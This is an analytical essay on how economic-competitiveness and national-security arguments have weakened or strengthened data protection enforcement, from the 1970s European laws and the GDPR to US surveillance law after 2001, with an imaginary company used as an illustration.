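# How competitiveness and security arguments have changed data protection enforcement, and what that suggests for AI safety rules

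## What data protection enforcement is and how it can be weakened

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, share and keep information about identifiable people. European countries began passing such laws in the 1970s. The best known today is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. For as long as these laws have existed, governments and companies have objected to them on economic grounds, arguing that they reduce a country's trade, investment or innovation, and on security grounds, arguing that they leave a state less able to stop attacks, crime or foreign threats. Some of these objections changed the law or the way regulators applied it, others failed, and occasionally protection ended up stronger. Lawmakers now hear both objections to AI safety rules, which are laws meant to keep AI systems from causing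 serious harm. About fifty years of data protection history provides evidence of how rules fare when they face these objections.

Data protection overlaps with privacy but is distinct from it. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) explains that privacy preserves a private life, while data protection concerns whether organisations use data fairly and with due process. Data protection therefore also covers information that is not secret or embarrassing. Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A location trace or an online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable, so a company may hold personal data about a user whose name it never learns.

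### From complaint to collected fine

Every EU country has at least one supervisory authority, an independent public body that enforces the GDPR. Its members may not seek or take instructions from anyone. They serve terms of at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job. Member states must give each authority the money, staff and premises it needs. The authority can demand documents, enter premises, order a company to change or stop what it does with data, and impose fines.

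Nodwell, an imaginary company used here to illustrate the procedure, runs a phone app that records how people sleep. It has 700 employees and a yearly turnover of €600 million, and it has been selling sleep records to life insurers without telling its users.

A case against Nodwell can start when the authority opens an inquiry on its own initiative or when a user complains. CNPD's *CHAPTER VIII*, the Luxembourg authority's copy of the GDPR articles on remedies and penalties, gives people the right to complain where they live, where they work or where they think the breach happened. They can also ask a non-profit group to complain for them. If the authority ignores the complaint or gives no news of it for three months, the complainant can take the authority to court.

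Enforcement procedure varies by country. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which handles cases against Meta, TikTok and other large technology companies, has outlined its procedure in twelve phases (DPC, 2019). An investigator gathers documents, drafts a report on the facts and the law, and lets the parties comment. A senior decision-maker who had no part in the investigation then writes a draft decision. If the case crosses borders, the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" has one authority lead on behalf of all the national authorities concerned, and the others receive the draft and may object. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, settles the matter by vote. The DPC can issue a final decision and choose a penalty only after these steps. It published the outline partly to show that it cannot impose fines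 summarily, so a slow case does not by itself mean that the regulator is lenient.

The penalty may be a warning, a reprimand, an order, a ban on some use of data, a fine, or several of these together. For the most serious breaches, a company can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nodwell's maximum is €24 million. The size of the fine depends on eleven factors, including the number of people affected, whether the company acted on purpose, how much it cooperated, and "any other aggravating or mitigating factor".

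Nodwell can then appeal to a court. The Irish Statute Book's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) gives a company 28 days to do so, and the court may hear evidence that the regulator never saw. If nobody appeals, the regulator must still ask a court to confirm the fine. The company owes nothing until a court does so. According to the DPC's *Fines* page, the regulator had imposed just over €4 billion by April 2026 and collected about €20 million, or half of one percent. A single €17 million fine on Meta made up most of that sum. Every larger fine was under appeal, including one against WhatsApp from August 2021. The gap results from judicial review, and the appeals may yet fail, but the total imposed is a poor measure of what companies have paid.

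### Five ways protection can fall

A data protection law can be strict on paper and still protect people poorly. Much of the GDPR was already in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, but few companies complied with the directive, which Hoofnagle and colleagues attribute to its low fines. As late as 2017, the French authority fined Facebook €150,000 for tracking users, the maximum it could impose. Lenschow et al. (2020), writing on environmental law, similarly advise scholars to study implementing measures and patterns of enforcement, where subtler changes in policy show up.

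"Erosion" here means a fall in the protection people actually receive. Many legal changes don't cause one. If Nodwell may report a data leak on one form instead of three, its users lose no protection. Some procedural reforms could even help them. *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the EU adopted common procedural rules for cross-border cases in November 2025. The rules include deadlines, and Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes that they cover cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

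The most direct way to lower protection is to change the law itself. The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act for consent, so where Nodwell relies on consent, it needs users to tick a box or do something equivalent. If legislators amended the definition so that silence counted, Nodwell could replace the box with a notice that hardly anyone reads, and the same sales would become lawful.

An exemption keeps a general rule but excludes some parties from it. For example, legislators might exempt companies with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of what they do with data. Nodwell, which has 700 employees, would then stop keeping them. Its duties to users would stay the same, but the authority would have much less to inspect after a complaint. Legislators also usually address security concerns through exemptions. The GDPR does not apply to police work or the prevention of threats to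 public security, which a separate directive covers, and it lets countries restrict some of its duties through national law.

Postponing a legal duty can weaken protection even when its wording stays the same, so the effect is easy to underrate. Suppose a law requires Nodwell to commission an outside audit of its health scores from January 2027, but in late 2026 legislators move the date to January 2029. Users then spend two more years with unaudited scores, and opponents gain two more years to seek repeal. A delay can be sensible, for instance when nobody has yet written the standards that auditors would apply. Whether it counts as erosion depends on what people go without in the meantime and on whether the new date holds.

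Legislators can also weaken enforcement without changing the law, by underfunding the regulator. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 staff members of supervisory authorities across all 27 member states. A large majority called inadequate money and staff a major obstacle. Authorities must handle every complaint, including petty ones, which leaves less time for other work. Some interviewees said their authority could not open any investigations on its own initiative. Regulators have an interest in saying they need bigger budgets, but it is plausible that underfunding limits them in this way, and the effect matters most for practices that users cannot see. If no user knows that Nodwell sells sleep records, nobody complains, and an authority whose twenty case handlers face 9,000 complaints a year is unlikely to find out.

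Data protection authorities can be left short of resources even when their budgets are not cut. FRA acknowledged that governments had raised these budgets when the GDPR was introduced. But the authorities' workload also grew, and later EU laws gave them more tasks.

The last way enforcement can weaken is through lenient discretion. The authority finds that Nodwell broke the law and could fine it up to €24 million, but issues only a reprimand. This can happen without any change to the law or the authority's budget. It is the hardest kind of erosion to prove, because leniency is often right. European regulators rarely expect perfect compliance, according to Hoofnagle and colleagues, and they routinely talk with companies as part of their work. A reprimand for a first offence that the company reported itself may be good regulation. Showing erosion requires a comparison, either with similar companies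 that were penalised more heavily or with an earlier draft of the decision that proposed a heavier penalty.

These methods differ in how much they expose the people who use them to criticism. Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level* borrows a scheme that sorts attempts to weaken policy by whether politicians actively decided to weaken it and whether they wanted the public to notice. Rewriting a law requires a vote, and somebody has to defend the change, whereas keeping a budget flat while complaints double may require no decision. A record of amendments alone would therefore miss much of what happened.

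### Three economic arguments and one about security

Data protection law also serves commercial aims. The GDPR's first article protects people's rights, and it also bars using data protection as a reason to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU. But "competitiveness" can refer to three separate claims, which are true under different conditions.

One argument against strict enforcement is that firms will move away. This is correct when moving frees a firm from the rule and costs it little. Leaving the EU does not free a company that keeps its EU customers, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A company that moved every engineer to Singapore would owe its users in Lyon the same duties as before. Moving within the EU can change which authority leads a company's cases, since that depends on where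 the company has its main establishment. A country that enforces strictly may therefore lose jobs to other member states, even if the EU as a whole loses none.

The claim that foreign rivals will win is about the firms that stay in Europe. On paper, the GDPR binds Nodwell and a Californian competitor equally when both sell in Lyon. The worry is better founded if the rival gains an advantage at home that it can use abroad, such as a sleep-prediction model trained on data Nodwell could not lawfully collect. It is also better founded if European authorities cannot in practice enforce the law against a company with no office in Europe, or if the two firms compete in a third country where only one of them is bound by the GDPR.

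Complaints about the cost of a rule can be fair even when foreign competition is not an issue. Fixed costs weigh most on small firms. For example, a €100,000 legal review takes 5 percent of a €2 million turnover but 0.01 percent of a €1 billion one. Even an accurate cost figure does not settle whether a rule is worth having, because that also depends on the rule's benefits. Claims about cost can also be wrong. Gravey and Jordan recount that the British government once attacked two EU nature conservation laws for "placing ridiculous costs on British businesses", a claim its own review later contradicted.

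The security argument is different because it sets one kind of protection against another. It is correct when three things are true: the rule really does block access to the data, the data would help prevent a real harm, and no less intrusive method would work as well. Outsiders often can't check the second condition because the evidence is secret. The GDPR excludes much police and security work, so anyone who blames it for a security failure also has to show that it applied. There is also a security argument for data protection, because thieves and foreign agencies cannot steal records that Nodwell never kept.

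### How to tell whether an argument caused a change

Complaints about red tape do not by themselves show that rules have been weakened, or that the complaints caused any weakening that followed. Gravey and Jordan used official documents and 17 interviews to study EU environmental law from 1992 to 2016, and found many demands to cut it but no large-scale weakening. In 1992 Britain listed 37 existing EU laws to repeal or weaken, and in 2001 the Commission set, but missed, a target of cutting the number of existing policies by a quarter. Supporters of cuts mostly failed to build a big enough coalition, and some of the early promises were never serious. Gravey and Jordan had already warned in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear* (2016) that talk of cutting rules may be a symbolic substitute for cutting them.

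Four questions therefore apply to every case, from the 1970s to 2026:

1. Did someone put the argument to the decision-maker before the decision?
2. Did the decision rely on it?
3. Would a rival explanation, such as ideology, cost to the public purse, legal difficulty or lack of staff, have produced the same result?
4. Did a court, a legislature or a scandal later reverse the change?

Competitiveness arguments can weaken data protection enforcement. Suppose a data protection authority drafts a €20 million fine against a company called Nodwell in February. In March the economy minister writes to the authority that Nodwell may cancel a new office. In June the authority issues a reprimand instead of the fine.

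The timing is consistent with the argument being a cause, but doesn't prove that it was. The published decision mentions Nodwell's cooperation but not the office, which is only weak evidence that the authority didn't rely on the argument. The law forbids the authority to take instructions, so if it gave way, it would have good reason to leave the letter out. Internal notes or testimony from officials would be stronger evidence. Politicians can also cite competitiveness to justify something they wanted anyway. Britain's 1992 list included laws that it was already struggling to implement at home, and it presented the cuts as a way to respect national decision-making. Germany then made a similar case in the name of competitiveness.

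The answer to the third question usually shows which explanation is right. If the authority also reprimanded five similar companies that had no office to cancel, ordinary practice explains the outcome without the letter. If it fined all five, the letter is the more likely cause. Often the explanations combine. An authority with four lawyers might have settled for a reprimand because it faced years in court against Nodwell and had also received the minister's letter, when neither would have been enough alone.

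A reversal shows how long a change lasted, but little about what caused it. Suppose a user challenges the reprimand and, three years later, a court orders the authority to decide again. The erosion was temporary, but the insurers have had the sleep records for those three years.

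## Trade fears and the first data protection laws, 1973–1995

The argument that data protection laws harm trade is nearly as old as the laws. The West German state of Hesse passed the first general data protection statute in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973 (Bing, 1984, *The Council of Europe Convention and the OECD Guidelines on Data Protection*). By 1977 people in the computer business were warning that such laws would obstruct trade. But fear of losing trade also pushed Britain to pass a law it had put off for a decade, and the European Community later required every member state to have such a law on the grounds that the single market needed it.

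### Why computer companies objected

In the 1970s multinational companies began processing data in one country about people in another. Siemens wanted to keep the records of all its employees worldwide in West Germany. Swedish trade unions objected because Germany had no privacy law in effect yet, and Sweden's Data Inspection Board refused to let the Swedish records leave the country. *The Debate on Trans-Border Data Flows* (1978), a report in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer on a symposium in Vienna, used the case to show what the new privacy laws could do. Germany's own act took effect in January 1978 and blocked exports of personal data to countries without similar protection.

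Companies at the symposium worried that national laws would conflict, so that obeying one country's rules would mean breaking another's. Supporters of regulation feared that firms would move their files to whichever country had the loosest rules, a "data haven". Both sides were arguing mostly about what might happen, and neither had much evidence. Nobody knew how much personal data crossed borders, and when a session chairman asked for newly discovered abuses, no one had any to report. The Swedish board had approved many transfers.

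American firms had the most to lose from the European rules. In 1980 the fifty largest American data processing companies earned 42 percent of their revenue abroad, according to *Transborder Data Flow* (Zimmerman 1982), which made the business case against the rules. Some countries, including Denmark and Norway, also extended data protection to information about companies. Zimmerman feared that a firm could then demand to inspect a rival's database on the pretext of correcting it, and learn about the rival's products and marketing. The complaint was fair, because a company's interest in its commercial secrets has little to do with anyone's private life.

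The more serious accusation was "data protectionism". Critics suspected that privacy laws could covertly do what tariffs do openly, shielding domestic firms from foreign competition, by forcing companies to process data at home, where local computer bureaux would get the work. Eger (1978) asked in the title of an article whether emerging restrictions on transnational data flows were "privacy protection or non-tariff trade barriers". In 1981 the chairman of the computer maker Burroughs gave a speech on "the New Protectionism".

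Proof of a protectionist motive was hard to find. Mendelsohn, a librarian at the University of Toledo, concluded that privacy laws had weakened international trade, but that no government had said it intended this. *Non‐Tariff Barriers to International Data Flow*, however, listed the competitiveness of national industries among governments' reasons for restricting data, alongside privacy and security. It found that multinationals were paying more for data processing, though trade had not yet suffered in the long term. *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows* pointed out that a state telephone monopoly could also hold back foreign data services without a privacy law, by refusing to lease them lines.

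### The OECD Guidelines and Convention 108

Two international organisations tried to stop national laws from conflicting. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) dealt mainly with trade and economic policy, and its members included the United States and Japan. The Council of Europe, which was separate from the European Community, dealt mainly with human rights.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) set out eight principles. Among other things, organisations should limit what they collect, state the purpose in advance, keep the data accurate and let people see and challenge their records. It also called on governments to avoid creating "unjustified obstacles to transborder flows of personal data" in the name of privacy, including laws whose obstacles would "exceed requirements for such protection".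 A country could still block a transfer if the receiving country did not yet substantially observe the Guidelines, or if someone was routing data abroad to get around the law at home. The Guidelines were voluntary, but this exception gave countries without a privacy law a commercial reason to pass one.

The Council of Europe opened Convention 108, a binding treaty, for signature in January 1981. A country could join only if its domestic law met the treaty's standards. According to the British government's notes to its Data Protection Act 2018, members were not supposed to restrict data flows to one another. They could, however, refuse to send personal data to a non-member that lacked a comparable law. Edwards and Savage (1990), in *Data Privacy*, identified this as a clear threat to British computer bureaux with customers overseas.

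Bing found the two texts remarkably similar despite their different origins, down to an identical definition of personal data. The trade organisation's Guidelines were broader in one respect, because they covered paper files as well as computer files. The computer industry had argued for this because it objected to rules that singled out its machines. The Convention required protection only for data processed by computer and let each country decide whether to include paper files. The British government chose not to include them.

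### Britain legislates to keep data coming in

Britain's Younger Committee, whose remit covered only the private sector, reported in 1972 that a data protection law would be premature, as *National Data Protection Laws after 1981* (2019) recounts. It proposed instead that computer users voluntarily follow a set of principles. A second committee, under Sir Norman Lindop, took 307 submissions and in 1978 recommended legally binding codes of practice and an independent authority that could make spot checks. Lindop had about forty codes in mind, for fields such as banking and employment, according to The Register's *Thatcher's data protection legacy*. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took office in May 1979 and shelved the report.

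Pressure from business revived the subject. In June 1980 a member of Parliament asked for a law so that British firms could process data for customers in Sweden, West Germany and five other countries that already had one. William Whitelaw, the Home Secretary, replied that he was aware of firms' concern and would like to hear of any actual effects, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament. In March 1981 he announced that the government would legislate, citing the OECD Guidelines and the Convention (Hansard, 1981). In January 1982 a Labour MP who campaigned for privacy used industry's concerns to argue for Lindop's full scheme, quoting the commercial director of Lucas Industries, a large manufacturer, who warned that without it the balance of payments would "suffer dramatically" (Hansard, 1982).

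Ministers were open about their reasons. Lord Hailsham, introducing the bill in the House of Lords, said that Britain had to ratify the Convention if its "infant industry in IT" was to survive. Whitelaw told the Commons: "We must not allow any excuse for sanctions against the United Kingdom." Hansard's *Data Protection Bill* records that his successor, Leon Brittan, called ratification the bill's "central target".

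So firms made the trade argument before the decision, and the government relied on it. Public anxiety about computers, which ministers also mentioned, is a weaker explanation because it had already led to two committees and no law, and Whitelaw conceded that there were few reported cases of misuse (Hansard, April 1983). The change since 1979 was in the international position. Lord Elwyn-Jones, who led for Labour in the Lords, accepted that the government had some concern for privacy but thought the Convention had put "a pistol to the Government's head" (Hansard, January 1983).

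British ministers were acting on a forecast, since the danger was still mostly in the future. In November 1982, a month before the government published its first bill, only Sweden had ratified the Convention, which Bing notes needed five ratifications to take effect. The forecast was reasonable because Sweden and Germany could already refuse transfers under their own laws.

### Why the British law was so thin

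A government that wants a law mainly to join a treaty has little reason to go beyond what the treaty requires. The Convention did not require protection for paper files, so the bill left them out. Whitelaw defended the omission, saying that covering paper would take "a monstrous bureaucracy". Later in the same debate, Roy Hattersley, speaking for Labour, pointed out that only 5 percent of medical records were on computers, and that a disreputable company could escape the law by moving its files back to paper.

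The original Convention did not require an independent authority either; a later protocol added that requirement. The government replaced Lindop's authority with a single Data Protection Registrar, who had a staff of 20, according to *The Data Protection Bill* (1983), a Conservative Party briefing. The registrar could order a company to change its practices or strike it off the register, but could not fine or audit it. The government also dropped Lindop's binding codes.

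The treaty allowed a minimal act, and the government wanted one partly because it disliked the cost of regulation. In March 1981 it rejected an independent authority, saying that it wanted to keep private-sector costs down. Exporters needed a law that foreign regulators would accept, while firms in general wanted few duties under it. A minimal act could satisfy both. The first bill lapsed because of the 1983 general election. The second exempted word processing and data that companies held only for payroll or accounts. Lord Elton, the minister in charge, argued in July 1983 that nobody lost protection through the payroll exemption because disclosure was strictly limited (Hansard). His argument is plausible. Even with the exemptions, the Confederation of British Industry complained that too many businesses would have to register.

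The treaty also stopped the government from falling below its minimum standards. The first bill would have let officials deny people access to their own records where this might prejudice immigration control. Opponents argued that the treaty did not allow this exemption, which would have defeated the purpose of the bill. Ethnic minority communities were also alarmed. Hansard's *Data Protection Bill* (1983) shows that the government dropped the clause without conceding that the treaty prohibited it. By contrast, the government refused to add an advisory committee or codes of practice drawn up by the registrar, neither of which the treaty required. But ministers did accept some improvements that had nothing to do with the treaty, such as letting courts correct inaccurate data without proof of damage.

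The Data Protection Act 1984 gave people in Britain their first general right to see computer records about themselves. Hattersley declined to vote against the bill for that reason, although he accused the government of choosing the "minimum proposals". But the Act led to weak enforcement. The Register's article, by a data protection trainer, says that most personal information sat in paper files outside the Act, and that managers saw little risk in ignoring the rules for the rest. Compliance often meant just filling in a 16-page form. The article also argues that later British governments continued to treat data protection as a business cost, which is relevant to the country's reforms after Brexit.

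### How the single market raised the standard

Convention 108 did not bind countries that declined to join. At the start of the 1990s several members of the European Community still had no law based on it, and the laws of the others differed considerably. The European Commission worried that stricter countries would block data transfers to laxer ones, as Sweden had done with Siemens.

The Community had no general power to legislate on human rights, but it could harmonise national laws where differences between them hampered the single market. It used that power, then in Article 100a of its treaty, to adopt the Data Protection Directive in 1995. The directive's first article set out a bargain in which member states had to protect people's privacy when organisations processed personal data, but could not restrict the flow of data to one another on privacy grounds.

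The directive's preamble states that harmonisation must not reduce existing protection and must aim for a high level of it. A market rationale alone does not favour high standards, since legislators could also have removed the barriers by making every country adopt the loosest national law. There was also a practical reason for high standards, because countries with strong laws were unlikely to give up their power to block transfers unless the others strengthened theirs.

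The directive required every member state to have a data protection law and an independent supervisory authority. Italy and Greece, which had no general data protection law in 1995, passed one within two years. Britain had to replace its 1984 Act with a new one, which took effect in March 2000 and covered organised paper files. Ministers had once considered covering such files unworkable. In exchange, national regulators could no longer block transfers to other member states on privacy grounds, whatever they thought of enforcement there. The directive generally allowed transfers outside the Community only where protection was "adequate", a condition that later led to the Safe Harbor arrangement with the United States.

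### Whether "protectionism" was a fair label

Yakovleva (2020), in *Privacy Protection(ism)*, argues that "protectionism" has no inherent meaning, and that the people who shape trade negotiations decide what it covers. American negotiators judge a rule chiefly by its economic efficiency, so they see a privacy law that slows data flows as a trade barrier. The EU gives fundamental rights equal weight, so it can regard the same law as legitimate. Yakovleva concludes that where to draw the line between protection and protectionism is a moral question that cannot be answered with trade economics.

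The Siemens case supports this. ITIF (2017), an American think tank, counts requiring government consent for transfers as "data protectionism" because it keeps foreign competitors out. The Swedish unions would have said the same refusal kept their members' records under the protection of a law. They could have agreed with ITIF on every fact and still disagreed about the label. Mendelsohn's distinction between effects and intentions doesn't settle the disagreement either, because nearly any restriction on transfers affects trade and hardly any government will admit to wanting that effect.

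Still, parts of the dispute were factual, such as whether a rule treated domestic and foreign firms alike, or whether a milder rule would have protected people equally well. Sweden refused Siemens because Germany had no privacy law in effect. If it had kept refusing for the same stated reason after the German act took effect in 1978, the charge of protectionism would have been much stronger. The OECD's test, whether an obstacle exceeds what protection requires, calls for this kind of factual inquiry. But someone first has to decide how much protection people should have, and Yakovleva is right that this can't be decided on grounds of efficiency.

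Yakovleva also holds that the "protectionism" label has shaped policy, but the early decades don't fit that claim well. Critics were using the label by the start of the 1980s, yet Britain legislated anyway and the European Community went further. British ministers called the threatened refusals "sanctions" and then changed British law to avoid them. At the time, opponents of data protection laws could cite little more than the OECD's voluntary Guidelines. The label is still in use. Theodorakis and Tzeferakou (2025) describe the GDPR as a common form of "digital protectionism" in the EU. Critics can now also invoke binding rules. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a South Centre paper, finds that trade agreements modelled on the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada restrict governments' power to regulate data flows across borders.

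## Privacy law and surveillance in the United States after September 2001

In 2001 the United States had no general data protection law, only separate statutes for particular fields such as credit reports, bank records and children's websites. In May 2000 its consumer protection agency had asked Congress for a general law on online privacy, but Congress did not pass one in the next two decades. The proposal was already in trouble before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, although its failure is often attributed to the government's turn from privacy to security after them. The attacks did transform the law on state surveillance.

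### Why Congress passed no online privacy law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In the late 1990s it mostly let websites regulate themselves. The FTC (2000) then surveyed a random sample of sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and most of the 100 most popular American commercial sites. It looked for four practices: telling visitors what the site collected, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping the data secure. Only 20 percent of the sites in the random sample and 42 percent of the popular ones followed all four, even in part. About 8 percent of the random sample displayed a seal from one of the industry's own enforcement schemes. The commissioners voted three to two to issue a report asking Congress to require all four practices.

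The two commissioners who disagreed made economic arguments. Orson Swindle complained in a 27-page dissent that the majority had not considered the cost of legislation, which he said might "severely stifle the thriving New Economy". Thomas Leary accepted that some legislation was appropriate but thought clear notices would usually be enough. He was also worried about domestic competition. He warned that a law covering only websites would put them at a disadvantage against ordinary shops, and he wanted the law to cover shops too.

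Timothy Muris, President George W. Bush's choice for chairman of the FTC, took over in June 2001. In a speech to a privacy conference in Cleveland on 4 October, Muris (2001) said it was too soon to conclude that anyone could write a workable law. A 1999 statute had required banks to send customers privacy notices, and customers received many notices that few people could understand. An FTC advisory committee had failed to agree on how to give people access to their data and keep it secure. Muris shared Leary's objection to a law for websites alone. He also wanted better figures on costs, which he expected consumers to pay eventually, and thought this more pressing because the internet's growth had slowed. He called for "more law enforcement, not more laws" and promised 50 percent more resources for privacy. He said national security was "outside the purview" of his agency.

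Peter Swire, President Clinton's former chief adviser on privacy, wrote that the attacks changed everything and that Congress lost interest in regulating how companies used information. Shoshana Zuboff took up his account in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She added that intelligence agencies came to want the data that companies such as Google were gathering, which gave the government a reason not to regulate those companies.

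The date of Muris's speech fits this account, but he said in it that he had developed his plan over the previous four months, so the work began well before the attacks. Swindle had raised the objection about cost sixteen months before them. The 2000 presidential election is a rival explanation. It was enough to change the FTC's position, because the majority in 2000 had been three to two and Muris succeeded one of the three.

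The attacks might still have influenced an official who did not admit it. In a speech eight months later, Muris said that 11 September had made it clearer than ever that privacy could not be an absolute right. He gave the example of bag searches at airports, then argued that commercial privacy also involved trade-offs. Of the FTC's own statements, this speech best supports Swire and Zuboff, but Muris had already taken his position by then and was using the attacks to illustrate it.

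Swire's claim was mainly about Congress, where it is more plausible because legislators had less time for anything other than terrorism. Even so, the Senate Commerce Committee approved an online privacy bill in May 2002, though the full Senate never voted on it. Republicans, who were generally less keen on such regulation, won control of the Senate that November. The attacks probably reduced the bill's chances, but even without them it would have faced a sceptical president, a hostile FTC majority and a slump in internet companies.

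Meanwhile, the FTC's enforcement grew. By June 2002 it had proposed a national do-not-call register for telemarketing and received more than 40,000 comments on it. It had also settled a case against the drug company Eli Lilly, which had accidentally revealed the email addresses of people using a reminder service on its Prozac website. Muris even used international competition as a reason for stricter enforcement. Because American companies now competed abroad, he gave priority to complaints that they had broken their promises under the Safe Harbor arrangement with Europe.

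His approach focused on harm from the misuse of data, whereas the FTC had previously focused on collection. A website that collected as much data as it could was unlikely to face enforcement if it made no promises about the data and caused no obvious harm. The law proposed in 2000 would have given that site's visitors a choice and a right to see their records. Strictly speaking, the change did not erode their protection, because they had never had those rights.

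### How surveillance law changed, 2001–2008

On the day Muris spoke in Cleveland, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some communications without court approval. The programme covered international calls and emails if the agency believed one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The agency also gathered records of Americans' calls and internet use in bulk.

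The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) had set the limit that Bush bypassed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government generally had to show probable cause that its target was a foreign power or an agent of one. It made its case to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side. The 2001 programme left FISA unchanged. Administration lawyers argued that the president could act outside the statute under his powers as commander in chief, together with Congress's authorisation to use force after the attacks. The *New York Times* revealed the programme to the public in December 2005.

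Congress changed the written law with the Patriot Act, which Bush signed on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. The House had passed it by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Before the Act, the FBI could use FISA to demand records only from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, and it needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 of the Act let it demand "any tangible things" from anyone, even if it did not suspect the person whose records it wanted. In 2006 Congress added a requirement that the records be relevant to an authorised investigation.

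The relevance requirement limited very little. In May 2006 the government asked the surveillance court to order telephone companies to hand over records of nearly all their customers' calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because investigators could find terrorists' contacts only by searching all of it. The court agreed in secret. This gave a statutory basis to a bulk programme that had previously relied on the president's authorisation alone, but the public could not have learned about the programme by reading the statute.

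Exposure of the warrantless programme led to dozens of lawsuits against telephone companies that had helped with it. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss these suits if the attorney general certified that the government had assured the companies in writing that their help was lawful. The companies still had a duty to protect customers' communications, but customers lost their remedy for past breaches and the chance to have an ordinary court examine what had happened.

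The same Act created section 702, under which the surveillance court approved general procedures instead of each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted a certification to the court, with procedures for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. If the court approved, the government could, for up to a year, order communications companies to help it monitor foreigners it reasonably believed to be abroad. The target did not have to be a spy or a terrorist, as long as the purpose was foreign intelligence. If an American emailed a target, the government could collect that message too, and the FBI could later search the data for that American by name.

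The security argument clearly contributed to these changes, since officials put it to Congress and legislators openly relied on it. Officials had sought some of the Patriot Act's powers without success in the 1990s, and the attacks created enough support in Congress to pass them. The 2008 Act also passed because the government needed a legal basis for surveillance it had already been carrying out and wanted companies to keep cooperating. For several years, hardly anyone outside the government could check whether the security argument was correct.

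### What the Oversight Board found

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was set up to do that checking. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks had recommended such a body, and in 2007 Congress made it an independent agency with access to classified information. It then had no members for more than four years. Its first full-time chairman, David Medine, took office in 2013. He had been the FTC's staff contact for the 2000 report on online privacy.

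A few days later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began disclosing the agency's secret programmes to journalists. His disclosures also affected the debate over the GDPR in Europe. Officials defended both the telephone records programme and section 702 by citing dozens of terrorist plots and other cases in which surveillance had helped. The Board reviewed the classified evidence and reached different conclusions about the two programmes.

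In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. Mostly the records had provided extra leads on people already under investigation, or reassurance that a foreign plot had no American connection. The government could usually have obtained the same information by asking for the records of particular suspects. By three votes to two, the Board also concluded that section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme, and recommended ending it.

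The Board's July 2014 report on section 702 was much more favourable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on information from the programme. The Board reviewed about thirty cases in which that information had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots, and about twenty in which it had supported an existing investigation. It judged the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but found that some features, including searches for Americans' communications, came close to the constitutional limit.

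Section 702 gave analysts the content of messages sent by people they had chosen to watch, often beyond the reach of an ordinary American warrant. The telephone programme gave them the calling habits of nearly everyone, though they could already get the useful part with a court order. A security argument can therefore be sound for one power and weak for another, even when the same officials make it for both with equal confidence.

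Whether section 702 is useful as a whole is a separate question from whether the FBI should be able to search the data collected under it for information about Americans without a warrant. In 2023 a three-to-two majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended requiring court approval for such searches. The majority had seen little evidence from the government that the searches were valuable.

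### Two programmes that Congress stopped

Congress had rejected a security argument long before the Board started work. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency was developing Total Information Awareness, a system meant to detect terrorists by searching huge numbers of records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for suspicious patterns. Press coverage that November caused an outcry. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, led an effort to restrict the project, and in September 2003 Congress cut off its funding.

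This was only two years after the attacks, so some proposals could be stopped despite the fear of terrorism. The project was easier to stop because it was public and not yet operating, and because no agency could claim that it had already prevented an attack. But Congress let intelligence agencies keep some of the tools for use against foreigners, and journalists later reported that parts of the research had continued under other names.

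The telephone records programme took longer to stop. Snowden exposed it in June 2013, and the Board rejected the main argument for it seven months later. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised it. The section was due to expire on 1 June. The programme's supporters in the Senate did not have the votes to renew the section unchanged, and on 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. The Act banned bulk collection, left the records with the telephone companies, and required the government to get a court order based on a specific search term, such as a suspect's number.

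The NSA stopped using the narrower system in 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to collect. The Board later found that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one new investigation. Section 215 expired in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it. But by the time the USA Freedom Act passed, the government had been collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk for almost fourteen years, at first without a court order.

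### What expiry dates achieved

Congress attached expiry dates to the most disputed surveillance powers, including section 215 and section 702, partly to reassure members who were being asked to act quickly. An expiry date means that supporters have to win a vote to keep a law, whereas otherwise opponents would have to win a vote to change it.

For years, Congress mostly renewed surveillance powers when they were due to expire. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act were due to lapse at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It renewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012 and again in 2018. Legislators facing a deadline do not want to be blamed for the next attack, and congressional leaders can use the lack of time to prevent amendments.

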